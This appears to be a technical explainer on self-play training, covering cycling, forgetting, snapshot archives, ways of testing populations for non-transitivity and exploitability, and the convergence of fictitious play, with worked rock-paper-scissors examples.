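# Archives of past agents in self-play training as a guard against strategic drift

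## Why agents trained against each other can go in circles

Self-play trains an agent on a competitive game by having it play copies of itself. The opponent improves whenever the agent does, so the agent always faces someone near its own level without needing a teacher. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, credits the method with superhuman play in chess and Go. In other games, each new version of the agent can beat the one before it, yet after many versions the agent is no stronger than it was near the start and may lose to opponents it used to beat. A common safeguard is to keep frozen copies of earlier versions in an archive and have the current agent play those as well. Judging such an archive requires understanding why agents go in circles, and much of the reason lies in the games themselves.

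### Basic terms

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. In a video game, it is usually a neural network that turns what the agent observes into a move. In rock-paper-scissors, it is three probabilities, one for each hand. A pure strategy always plays the same hand, and a mixed strategy randomizes among hands.

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, meaning that one side's gain is the other side's loss. It is also symmetric, since both players have the same options and the same payoffs. Chess is not quite symmetric, because White moves first, but *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) gets round this by treating two games, one from each side of the board, as a single game. The payoffs of rock-paper-scissors, for the player named on the left, are:

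| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. The best response to rock is paper. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time, paper 30% of the time and scissors 20%, rock scores −0.1 per game on average, scissors −0.2 and paper +0.3, so paper is again the best response.

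A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly mixed, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In this game's equilibrium, both players choose each hand at random with equal probability. Every reply to that mixture earns zero on average, which is also the value of the game, the average result when both sides play perfectly.

Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent can win against a policy beyond the value of the game. Pure rock has an exploitability of 1, the earlier lopsided mixture has 0.3, and the equal mixture has 0. Nobody can compute the exact best response in a large game, so *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) uses the usual substitute of freezing the policy and training a fresh agent to beat it. This can underestimate exploitability, because the fresh agent may miss a weakness.

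### Every step a win

In naive self-play, an agent trains only against its latest copy. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a loop that finds a policy that does better against the current one, makes that the current one, and repeats. Suppose the loop starts at rock and finds an exact best response each time.

| Step | New policy | Against the previous policy | Against the policy two steps back | Exploitability |
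|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | rock | – | – | 1 |
| 1 | paper | +1 | – | 1 |
| 2 | scissors | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | rock | +1 | −1 | 1 |

The fifth column shows that the agent never becomes harder to beat, and at step 3 it has returned to its starting policy. The fourth column shows each policy losing to the one from two steps earlier. A developer who watched only the third column would miss this, because that column shows only perfect victories.

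Even when players shift their probabilities a little at a time instead of jumping between hands, each in the direction that pays best at the moment, their policies orbit the equilibrium without settling on it. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) reviews this result for the replicator dynamic, the most widely used model of evolution in games, in which a strategy's share of the population grows when it scores above average. In continuous time, the population keeps a constant distance from a fully mixed equilibrium, on a standard measure of the difference between distributions. When simulated in discrete steps, it moves further away. Savcı ran gradient-based self-play on rock-paper-scissors for 5,000 steps and measured a final exploitability of 1.999. His measure adds up what both players could gain, so the worst possible score is 2.

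The average of all the policies along such an orbit approaches the equilibrium, but someone who trains a neural network in the ordinary way and keeps only the last version doesn't get that average.

### Transitive and cyclic games

Balduzzi and colleagues explain why self-play did so well at chess and Go by splitting games into two components. The function φ(v, w) gives the result of agent v against agent w, for example v's probability of winning minus one half, and is positive when v has the advantage. In a symmetric zero-sum game, φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v).

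A game is transitive, in their definition, if every agent has a rating f such that

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

The opponent's rating is then a constant that v cannot affect, and whatever improves v against one opponent improves it equally against all others. If version 2 beats version 1 and version 3 beats version 2, version 3 must beat version 1 by the sum of the two margins. The Elo system used in chess also gives each player a rating, but it uses an S-shaped curve to convert the difference between two ratings into a win probability. The curve is nearly flat at its ends, so an agent learns almost nothing from an opponent far below it. Self-play suits games of this kind because it keeps supplying opponents of equal strength.

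A game is cyclic if every agent's results average out to zero over all possible opponents:

∫ φ(v, w) dw = 0 for every v.

Each row of the rock-paper-scissors table sums to zero, so the game is fully cyclic. In such a game, a gain against one agent always comes with a loss against others, and *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) concludes that improving an individual agent does not matter.

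Few games are purely one or the other. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game, and their proof doubles as a recipe. Take each agent's average result against the whole population and call it the rating f(v). The differences f(v) − f(w) form the transitive part. Subtract them from the actual results, and what remains is the cyclic part. It must average to zero for every agent, because the subtraction has removed exactly that agent's average. (The ratings themselves average to zero, since every win in the population is someone else's loss.)

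The recipe can rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose that A beats B in 60% of games, A beats C in 60%, and B beats C in 90%. These head-to-head results rank the agents A, B, C. But subtracting one half from each win rate and averaging over all three agents, with a zero for each agent against itself, gives ratings of 0.07 for A, 0.10 for B and −0.17 for C, which puts B above A.

| Pair | Actual result | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
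|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.10 | −0.03 | +0.13 |
| B against C | +0.40 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| C against A | −0.10 | −0.23 | +0.13 |

The last column has the pattern of rock-paper-scissors, even though the three agents don't form a cycle. B also gets a higher rating than A, although A beats B. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that Elo ratings go wrong on tables of this shape. The term "transitive" has two meanings. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the weaker one, which only requires that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Balduzzi and colleagues also require A's margin over C to equal A's margin over B plus B's margin over C. A large cyclic part in their sense is therefore a reason to look for cycles, but doesn't prove that there are any.

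The split also depends on which agents are in the population. Adding a second copy of scissors to the rock-paper-scissors table raises rock's average from 0 to +0.25 and lowers paper's from 0 to −0.25, even though no strategy has changed. An archive full of near-duplicates would distort its ratings in the same way.

### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues use a simple geometric game to show what a cyclic game looks like when policies can vary smoothly, as neural networks do. Each agent is a point in a disc, with two coordinates. With the sign convention of Lechon-Alonso and colleagues, the payoff is

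φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

One agent's payoff against another is the product of their distances from the centre and the sine of the angle between them. An agent beats those up to half a turn counterclockwise from it and loses to those up to half a turn clockwise. Its advantage is greatest at a right angle and grows with distance from the centre, while two agents on the same line through the centre tie. Three agents evenly spaced on a circle around the centre play rock-paper-scissors, with paper a third of a turn clockwise from rock and scissors a third of a turn clockwise from paper. An agent at the centre ties with every other agent and is the equilibrium.

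In this game, an agent improves its score against an opponent fastest by moving in the direction of the opponent's position vector, rotated 90 degrees clockwise. In self-play the opponent is a copy of the agent, so the agent always moves at right angles to the line joining it to the centre, and it keeps circling. Each finite step also carries it slightly outwards. Exploitability equals the agent's distance from the centre times the radius of the disc, so the agent becomes easier to exploit as it circles, until it reaches the rim.

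The disc game matters because it also appears inside other games. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues show that any symmetric zero-sum game with a finite list of strategies becomes a sum of disc games after a change of coordinates, and they extend the result to nearly all such games with continuous strategies. Bertrand and colleagues show that, leaving borderline cases aside, the agents in a disc game form a cycle only if they surround the centre. If they all lie to one side of it, they can be ranked from best to worst. A training run that has covered only one side of the centre therefore looks like steady progress. Balduzzi and colleagues make the same point with rock-paper-scissors, where someone who has seen only rock and paper will conclude that paper is better.

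Rock-paper-scissors cycles occur even in chess. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counts them in records of human games from two online servers. StarCraft II is a stronger case, and Bertrand and colleagues quote the team behind AlphaStar, an agent for that game, as calling self-play "more forgetful" there.

Even in a game with cycles, however, naive self-play sometimes works without going round them. Savcı trained agents by naive self-play on several board games and measured how often a fresh opponent could learn to beat the resulting agent. On Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess, that rate fell from 52% after 250 updates to 28% after 1,000, and the final policy was harder to exploit than those from the four alternative methods he tried. On Connect Four, the rate stayed around 80% or above. He reads that flat curve as a sign of cycling, but it would look much the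 same if the agent had failed to learn, as he believes happened on the larger game of Hex. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher.

### Cycling, forgetting and drift

Writers on self-play often treat three things as one. Samvelyan, for example, describes cyclic behaviour and the forgetting of earlier opponents as a single limitation.

Agents cycle when they move through a series of strategies, each of which beats the last, and then return to an earlier one. The smallest cycle has three strategies, and *Digital Red Queen* (2026) counts cycles of this form, in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a.

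An agent forgets when it loses the ability to beat an opponent that an earlier version could beat. This happens in every cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, scissors replaces paper but cannot beat rock, as paper could. Forgetting can also happen without a cycle. A chess agent might learn to punish a dubious opening, then lose that skill because its later copies never play the opening and further training changes the network's weights. A single policy could hold both the old skill and the new ones, so the agent can relearn what it forgot. But no pure strategy in rock-paper-scissors beats both rock and paper, so an agent caught in that cycle has to learn to mix its moves.

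*ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of self-play in simulated badminton, points out that a policy can improve against its current pool of opponents while getting worse against an older style. This forgetting does not by itself show that the players are going in circles.

Strategic drift, the broadest of the terms, is change in how agents play that comes from adapting to one another and does not make them better against opponents in general. Cycling is one form of it. Another form involves no loss of strength. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of a population with two copies of scissors that get identical results against everyone. An agent that moved from one copy to the other might look quite different to a spectator, but its row of the payoff table would stay the same. *ShuttleArena* warns of something similar in practice, because a simple measure such as average shot speed can level off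 while the players' tactics are still changing. Win rates cannot reveal this kind of drift, and whether it matters depends on what the agents are for.

### What an archive is

A snapshot is a copy of an agent frozen at one point in training, and an archive is the stored set of snapshots that current agents train or test against. There are three reasons to expect snapshots to be useful opponents. First, *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) notes that an agent playing its current copy faces an opponent that changes with every update, while a frozen opponent stays the same. Second, snapshots discourage an agent from forgetting how to handle earlier strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, scissors earns +1 against paper alone, but against rock and paper in equal shares it earns 0 while paper earns +0.5, so an agent that still has to face rock has no reason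 to switch from paper to scissors. Third, a mix of snapshots may be harder to exploit than any single one. Rock, paper and scissors are each as exploitable as a policy can be, but a run that has gone through the full cycle has all three in its archive, and mixing them equally gives the equilibrium.

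## How to test a population for cycling and forgetting

Suppose a training run has produced five snapshots, numbered in order of training. Each beats its predecessor in 80% of games, but snapshot 5 loses to snapshot 1. A developer who checked only matches between consecutive snapshots would see steady progress and miss this loss. The table shows the percentage of games each row's snapshot wins against each column's.

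| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| **2** | 80 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **3** | 80 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| **4** | 80 | 80 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| **5** | 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 50 |

### The payoff table

A table like this, with the results of every stored agent against every other, is called a payoff table. It comes first because most of the other tests use all or part of it. Its drawback is its size. An archive of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for five agents and 404,550 for 900. At 100 games per pair, enough to measure an even match to within about five percentage points, 900 agents need about 40 million games.

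Filling in the table during training, with each new snapshot playing all the stored ones, spreads the matches out but does not reduce their number. Playing only a sample of the snapshots reduces it. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, bred two competing populations of simulated creatures for 500 generations and played only the champions of about every tenth generation against each other, which cut the number of matches by a factor of 100. They argue that this loses short-term detail but preserves long-term trends. This is true of slow trends, but the sample would miss a cycle that repeated every ten generations, because every sampled champion would come from the same point in the cycle. Varying the gap between samples avoids this.

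Forgetting shows up down a column, which gives the results of successive snapshots against one fixed opponent. Column 1 runs 50, 80, 80, 80, 20. Snapshots 2 to 4 could beat snapshot 1 but snapshot 5 cannot, so the agent has forgotten something. Miconi and Channon found a case of this in one of their runs. A champion from around generation 110 could beat every sampled champion of the rival population, whether earlier or later. Selection still replaced it with a creature that scored better against the current rival champion, and the replacement's line then lost to rivals that the old champion would have beaten.

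One test for cycles is to count the trios of agents that form one. In any other trio, exactly one agent beats both of the others. An agent with w wins beats both of the others in w(w − 1)/2 trios, so the number of cycles is the total number of trios minus the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all agents. The five snapshots beat 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 opponents, which gives 10 − (0 + 0 + 1 + 3 + 3) = 3 cycles, all of which contain snapshots 1 and 5. Noise also produces cycles. If all the agents were equally strong and chance decided the winner of each pair, a quarter of all trios would form cycles, so only cycles with clear margins should count.

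Comparing whole rows of the table helps test whether the agent has returned to an old strategy, which a cycle alone does not prove. Miconi and Channon treat champions with similar results against all opponents as probably the same type of creature. Snapshot 5's row matches none of the earlier ones, so this run has not yet returned to its starting strategy. If a sixth snapshot had nearly the same row as snapshot 1, the run would probably have returned to that strategy.

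### Why Elo ratings hide cycles

Developers often summarize a payoff table with Elo ratings. The curve that turns the difference between two ratings into a predicted win probability is:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)/400)).

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proved in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that Elo ratings settle when each agent's predicted total of wins equals its actual total, regardless of which opponents it beat. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 80% of games. Every agent wins 80% against one opponent and 20% against the other, an average of 50%, so all three get the same rating. Elo then predicts an even match for every pair, even though one agent in each pair wins 80% of the games.

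The same paper has a real example from Go, with two variants of AlphaGo and an older program, Zen. The value variant relied on a network that judges positions, and the policy variant relied on a network that proposes moves. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three matches.

| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | Prediction with two extra numbers per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
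| Value variant against policy variant | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy variant against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value variant | 60% | 42% | 55% |

The last column comes from an extended rating that also places each agent at a point in a plane and adds the payoff of a disc game to the rating difference. It predicts all three winners correctly. But several scores per player are harder to interpret than one when the game is not transitive, as Bertrand and colleagues say of their own extension of Elo.

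A quick way to check whether Elo suits a table is to take three agents and multiply A's odds of beating B by B's odds of beating C and C's odds of beating A. Elo can reproduce all three results only if the product is 1. For the 80% cycle, it is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. But a product far from 1 does not prove there is a cycle. The three agents that the averaging recipe ranked in the wrong order have a product of 9 and form no cycle.

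### The lowest win rate against the past

A more direct test for forgetting is to play the current agent against every past version and record its worst result. AlphaStar's developers used this measure. The next table compares it with the other summaries of the five snapshots, with Elo ratings centred on zero.

| Snapshot | Win rate against predecessor | Average win rate against the other four | Elo rating (approximate) | Lowest win rate against earlier snapshots |
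|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 35% | −90 | – |
| 2 | 80% | 35% | −90 | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 50% | 0 | 80% |
| 4 | 80% | 65% | +90 | 80% |
| 5 | 80% | 65% | +90 | 20% |

Only the last column shows the problem. The Elo ratings put snapshot 5 joint first and predict that it will beat snapshot 1 in 74% of games, but it wins 20%.

Testing one new agent against 900 old ones takes 900 matches, instead of the 404,550 needed to play every pair of old agents. The lowest of many noisy win rates is misleading, though. If an agent truly even with all 900 played 100 games against each, its lowest win rate would be about 34% by luck alone. Replaying the few worst pairings and counting only the new games corrects for this.

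Miconi and Channon describe a variant that takes even less computation, the dominance tournament. The first champion starts a list of dominant agents, and a later champion joins only if it beats every agent already on the list. Snapshots 1 to 4 would all join, but snapshot 5 would not. New agents play only those on the list, so the test can miss when a population loses the ability to beat an agent that never joined.

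### Comparing whole populations

In a cyclic game no single agent can be good against everyone, so it makes more sense to ask whether the population as a whole has improved. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a measure for this in their 2019 paper on transitive and cyclic games, called relative population performance. Two players each own a population, P and Q, and each chooses an agent from their own to play. Let p and q be the equilibrium probabilities with which they choose. The measure is the average result:

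v(P, Q) = Σ pᵢ qⱼ φ(i, j), summed over every i in P and j in Q,

where φ(i, j) is again i's win rate against j minus one half. A positive value means that P is stronger. If there are several equilibria, they all give the same value.

P is all five snapshots and Q is the first four, so comparing them shows whether snapshot 5 added anything. Only agents 4 and 5 matter in P, and only agents 1 and 4 matter in Q.

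| | against 1 | against 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | +0.3 | 0 |
| **5** | −0.3 | +0.3 |

If P's owner plays snapshot 4 with probability x and snapshot 5 otherwise, the average result is 0.3x − 0.3(1 − x) against snapshot 1 and 0.3(1 − x) against snapshot 4. Both equal 0.1 when x = 2/3. Q's owner can limit P's average result to 0.1 by playing snapshot 1 a third of the time and snapshot 4 otherwise. So v(P, Q) = 0.1, and the archive with snapshot 5 would win 60% of games against the archive without it.

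If P contains only snapshot 5, the value is much lower, at −0.3, because Q's owner always answers with snapshot 1. For a single agent, relative population performance is its lowest win rate minus one half. Adding snapshot 5 to the archive is therefore useful, but replacing the archive with it would make the population much weaker.

This measure also misses some differences between populations. A population that only gains members can never score below zero against its earlier self, so the score cannot show that the newest agent has got worse. Balduzzi and colleagues describe two populations that each contain a rock, a paper and a scissors, where one set wins its matches more reliably. Their relative performance is zero because each population can tie on average by mixing its agents, but the more reliable set would win more against an opponent that only plays rock.

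The result also depends on which agents count as the population. Balduzzi and colleagues compared naive self-play with three other training methods on Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide coins between contested areas. Self-play came last when they counted only its final agent, but it slightly outperformed two of the other methods when they counted every agent it had produced.

### Training a fresh opponent

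All of these tests use only stored agents. At the equilibrium of the full five-snapshot table, a player chooses snapshots 1, 4 and 5 with equal probability. None of the five can beat that mixture on average, but an agent outside the archive might.

Researchers can test a policy for exploitable weaknesses by freezing it and training a fresh agent against it, as Savcı did. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that fixing one player's policy turns the game into an ordinary learning problem for the other, so standard reinforcement learning works. They also let the new agent search ahead and consult the frozen policy while searching.

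Their results show how far head-to-head scores can mislead. In Leduc poker, a very small poker game, an agent trained with a standard learning method lost 0.72 per game to a near-equilibrium strategy. The best possible opponent would have won 2.39 per game from this agent, averaged over the two seats, slightly more than from a player who acts at random. In Liar's Dice, the corresponding figures were 0.66 and 0.79, a much smaller gap.

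Timbers and colleagues also measured how much such opponents miss. In these two small games, neural-network opponents found between 86% and 97% of the true exploitability. In a larger poker game, the trained opponent found 99% of what a random player could lose but only 69% of what a player who always calls could lose. A hand-written poker method found 65% for the random player and 99% for the player who always calls. It is therefore worth training or writing several different kinds of opponent and keeping the worst result for the frozen agent.

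The choice of opponent can also change which agent looks hardest to exploit. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) tested agents for the board game Diplomacy against two kinds of exploiter, which are agents built to find weaknesses in others. Two of the training methods produced agents that were less exploitable by the simpler kind than an agent trained to imitate recorded games, but the comparison was less clear against the strongest exploiters found.

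To test for cycling, it is most useful to repeat this on snapshots from several stages of training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) does so for Solly, an agent that plays Liar's Poker, and finds that a fresh opponent wins less against later snapshots. Exploitability that stays high or rises and falls is a warning, though a flat trend is ambiguous, as it was in Savcı's Connect Four runs. In the five-snapshot example, every snapshot loses 80% of its games against at least one other. On a scale where 0.5 means losing every game, each therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.3, which fresh opponents could only raise.

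Timbers and colleagues recommend also recording how much training the new opponent needed. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, but learning to beat the first takes much longer.

### Progress against whom?

Researchers who study competitive coevolution, in which populations evolve against each other, have terms for what these tests measure. In *The Road to Everywhere*, Miconi (2007) argues that one agent is better than another only relative to some set of opponents, and distinguishes three kinds of progress. New agents show local progress if they do better than their ancestors against current opponents, historical progress if they do better against all the opponents met so far, and global progress if they do better against all possible opponents.

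Snapshot 5 makes local progress, since it beats snapshot 4. It averages 65% against the first four snapshots, while snapshot 4 averages 72.5% (counting its result against itself as 50%), so snapshot 5 makes no historical progress by that measure. The table cannot show whether snapshot 5 makes global progress.

Payoff tables, lowest win rates against past agents and comparisons with earlier populations all use opponents from the same run, so at best they measure historical progress. An agent trained against an archive has practised against exactly these opponents, so a good score may mean only that it has learned to beat them. In predator-prey experiments that Miconi discusses, agents trained against an archive beat their own ancestors more reliably, but in some settings they lost to agents trained without one.

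A partial exception is Sevan Ficici's proof, reported by Miconi, that historical progress does imply global progress if the aim is a Nash equilibrium. But the result requires keeping every past agent and comparing new candidates against all of them, which quickly becomes impractical. The result also doesn't hold for the more usual aim of a high average score.

### Held-out opponents

Estimating global progress requires opponents from outside the run. Miconi and Channon compare this to separating training data from test data in machine learning. They took two runs of two populations each and tested every sampled champion against the 150 champions of the other three populations. Several champions from one population had beaten every sampled opponent in their own run. Two of them also beat nearly all 150, but others with the same perfect record did much worse. In the other run, one population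 included champions with perfect records but did worse on the wider test than a population that had no such champions.

The best source of held-out opponents is a set of independent training runs, which *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) also recommends. Each run should start from different random weights, and some should use a different training method, since runs that share a method or a starting network may have the same weaknesses. The test set should include agents from several stages of each run, because a set of very weak or very strong opponents cannot distinguish between the agents being tested.

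Including opponents that other people built also helps. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) tested agents against 43 programs entered in tournaments, some of them deliberately weak, and measured average score and exploitability. Several learning methods generalized well across these programs but still lost to the best of them.

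*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* suggests also testing agents against later snapshots from the same run. These opponents are new to the earlier agents but not neutral, because they were trained to beat their immediate predecessors. In the five-snapshot example, snapshot 1 wins 80% of its games against snapshot 5, while snapshots 2, 3 and 4 win only 20%. The drop may not reflect a general decline, because snapshot 5 had trained to beat snapshot 4 and was therefore an especially hard opponent for it.

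Held-out opponents must stay out of the training archive, and developers should not use them to decide which snapshot to keep or when to stop training, because each such decision favours agents that happen to do well against those opponents. Developers can avoid this by using a small set of opponents for everyday decisions and a separate set for the final test, as long as they replace the final set once its results have influenced the next round of training.

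## Training against the average of all past agents

The simplest way to use an archive is to keep every past agent and train each new one against all of them equally. George Brown proposed this procedure in 1951 as a way to solve zero-sum games and called it fictitious play. Two players play the same game over and over. Before each round, each player counts how often the opponent has made each move so far, then plays the best response to those frequencies. If x̄ₜ is the average of a player's first t moves and b is the player's next move, the new average is

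x̄ₜ₊₁ = x̄ₜ + (b − x̄ₜ)/(t + 1).

Old and new moves therefore have equal weight. Each move corresponds to a snapshot, and the average corresponds to an archive from which the learner draws opponents with equal probability.

### Nine rounds of rock-paper-scissors

Suppose both players open with rock. The game is symmetric, so if they also break ties in the same way, they make the same move in every round and one record covers both. Each score in the table is the total that a hand would have earned against all the moves so far. For rock, this is the number of scissors minus the number of papers. In each new round, the players choose the hand with the highest score, and in a tie they choose the one they did not just play.

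| Round | Move | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Scores of rock, paper, scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, +1, −1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1, +1, 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2, +1, +1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | scissors | 1, 2, 1 | −1, 0, +1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | scissors | 1, 2, 2 | 0, −1, +1 | 0.20 |
| 6 | scissors | 1, 2, 3 | +1, −2, +1 | 0.17 |
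| 7 | rock | 2, 2, 3 | +1, −1, 0 | 0.14 |
| 8 | rock | 3, 2, 3 | +1, 0, −1 | 0.13 |
| 9 | rock | 4, 2, 3 | +1, +1, −2 | 0.11 |

The last column is the highest score divided by the number of rounds. It falls steadily because the highest score stays at 1 while the number of rounds grows. After 900 rounds, the players have chosen rock 301 times, paper 299 times and scissors 300 times, and the average has an exploitability of about 0.001. The moves themselves never settle, because under this tie rule the players continue in runs of three forever.

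Under most other rules, the runs get longer. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works through the same game with ties always broken in the order rock, paper, scissors. The players then choose rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. After 900 rounds they have just finished a run of 59 scissors, and have chosen rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times. The average still approaches one third each, but more slowly, and its exploitability at this point is 0.022. The runs lengthen because a single move's effect on the average shrinks faster than the average's distance from the equilibrium, so it takes more moves each time to change which hand is best.

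### The mixture converges, not the newest agent

In both versions, the newest move is always a pure hand and is as exploitable as in naive self-play. Only the average improves, so a developer who wants the benefit of fictitious play has to deploy the whole archive, for example by drawing one past agent at random for each game.

Mixing the saved snapshots after a run of naive self-play is also not enough. This works in ordinary rock-paper-scissors because the naive loop plays each hand equally often, which matches the equilibrium. But suppose rock wins 2 points instead of 1 when it beats scissors. The best response to each single hand is unchanged, so naive self-play still cycles from rock to paper to scissors, and its snapshots average one third each. Against that mixture, rock earns (2 − 1)/3, or a third of a point per game, however long the run lasts. The equilibrium is now one quarter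 rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors. Fictitious play approaches it because each new move is a reply to the mixture of past moves and corrects its current imbalance.

### Where the guarantee holds

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play approaches equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. The proof holds for any opening moves and any way of breaking ties.

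The average may never settle on one strategy. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) studies games in which a player has a range of equilibrium strategies. In one example, a player with two moves is in equilibrium when choosing the first with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. Moon proves that if every strategy in such a range uses every move, and the player starts without prior beliefs, the average never settles on any one of them. An archive could therefore become almost impossible to exploit while its mixture of playing styles kept changing.

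Outside two-player zero-sum games, the average may not approach equilibrium. Lloyd Shapley published the best-known counterexample in 1964. In one version, the first player scores a point for matching the second player's hand, the second scores a point for playing the hand that beats the first player's, and nobody loses points. At equilibrium, both players again play each hand a third of the time. If both open with rock and keep their current hand in a tie, play goes through phases of 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29 and 44 rounds. Eventually each phase is about 1.47 times as long as the one before and makes up about a third of the history by the time it ends, so the averages keep swinging. In rock-paper-scissors with Wang's tie rule, by contrast, the nth run takes up 2n − 1 of the first n² rounds, a share that shrinks towards zero.

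Training can fail in the same way in a zero-sum game with three players. One example is Shapley's game with an added third player who makes no choices and whose score is the negative of the other two players' combined score. This matters for populations of agents because they often interact in groups of more than two or have partly shared interests.

Fictitious play converges in some games that are not zero-sum, including those where all players have identical interests. It also converges in potential games, where a single function tracks what any player gains by changing strategy. However, *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that convergence in potential games can take exponentially long in the worst case.

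### How many past agents it takes

In Wang's version of rock-paper-scissors, the exploitability of the average after t rounds is about 0.67/√t, so reducing it to 0.01 takes about 4,400 rounds. If each round means training a new agent, the method trains about 4,400 agents to approximate a mixture of three hands, all of which were in the archive by round 5. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the subject of the next section, avoid this waste by computing how often to play each stored agent.

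Convergence can be much slower in larger games. A 1958 analysis of Robinson's proof shows only that the error shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m + n − 2)), where m and n are the numbers of moves available to the two players. Under that bound, halving the error when each player has ten moves could take up to 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the rate is t^(−1/2) in all games, which would mean that halving the error takes only four times as many rounds.

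Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan disproved the strong form of this conjecture in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014). They showed that fictitious play can converge at a rate of only t^(−1/n) in a game with n moves where the payoff depends only on whether the players choose the same one. But their proof lets an adversary break each tie as harmfully as possible. With a fixed tie rule, fictitious play converges at Karlin's rate in the same game, and *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) argued that the conjecture is probably true if it specifies how to break ties.

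Wang showed that it was not, with a ten-move game in which no ties occur after the first round. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then built a series of games on which fictitious play converges more and more slowly, without limit, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

| Game | Moves per player | Error after t rounds | Rounds needed to halve the error |
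|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 3 | t^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| Wang | 10 | t^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
| Abernethy and colleagues | 20 | t^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
| Abernethy and colleagues | 76 | t^(−1/8) | 256 times as many |

The last three games are artificial, and nobody knows how common such behaviour is in games that people play. Abernethy and colleagues leave open which features of a game guarantee Karlin's rate. Robinson's theorem gives no useful estimate of when to stop, so a developer has to measure exploitability as the archive grows.

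### From moves to learned policies

A poker player makes many decisions in a game, each with only partial information. Brown's fictitious play treats every complete plan for the game as one move, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game. In *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015) showed how to carry it out one decision at a time.

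The main difficulty is how to average two policies. Suppose one policy enters 10% of hands and then always bluffs, while another enters 90% and never bluffs. A player who picks one of them at random before each hand enters half of all hands, but uses the bluffing policy in only a tenth of those. The averaged policy should therefore bluff 10% of the time after entering, although the plain average of the two bluffing rates is 50%. At each decision, the correct method weights each policy by how likely its own earlier choices are to lead there.

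Heinrich and colleagues used this weighting in an algorithm called extensive-form fictitious play, or XFP. It computes an exact best response to the opponent's average policy, adds it to the player's own average and repeats. In Leduc poker, XFP came much closer to equilibrium than a version that averaged each decision separately, in all five runs of 400,000 rounds. But it has to examine every state of the game in every round, which is too much work in a large game.

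Their second algorithm, fictitious self-play, replaces both exact calculations with learning from sampled games. In each round:

1. The agents play some games and store the results in two memories, one for experience against opponents and one for the agent's own behaviour.
2. Each agent learns an approximate best response from the first memory by reinforcement learning.
3. Each agent updates its average policy from the second memory by supervised learning, which here means learning to predict its own past choices.

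A theorem by Leslie and Collins gives some support for these approximations. It extends fictitious play's guarantee to approximate best responses if their errors shrink to zero. It also requires the weight of each new response to shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that the weights add up to infinity. Weighting all responses equally satisfies this, since each new response then gets a weight of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Heinrich and colleagues left open whether a fixed amount of training per round can make the errors shrink as required.

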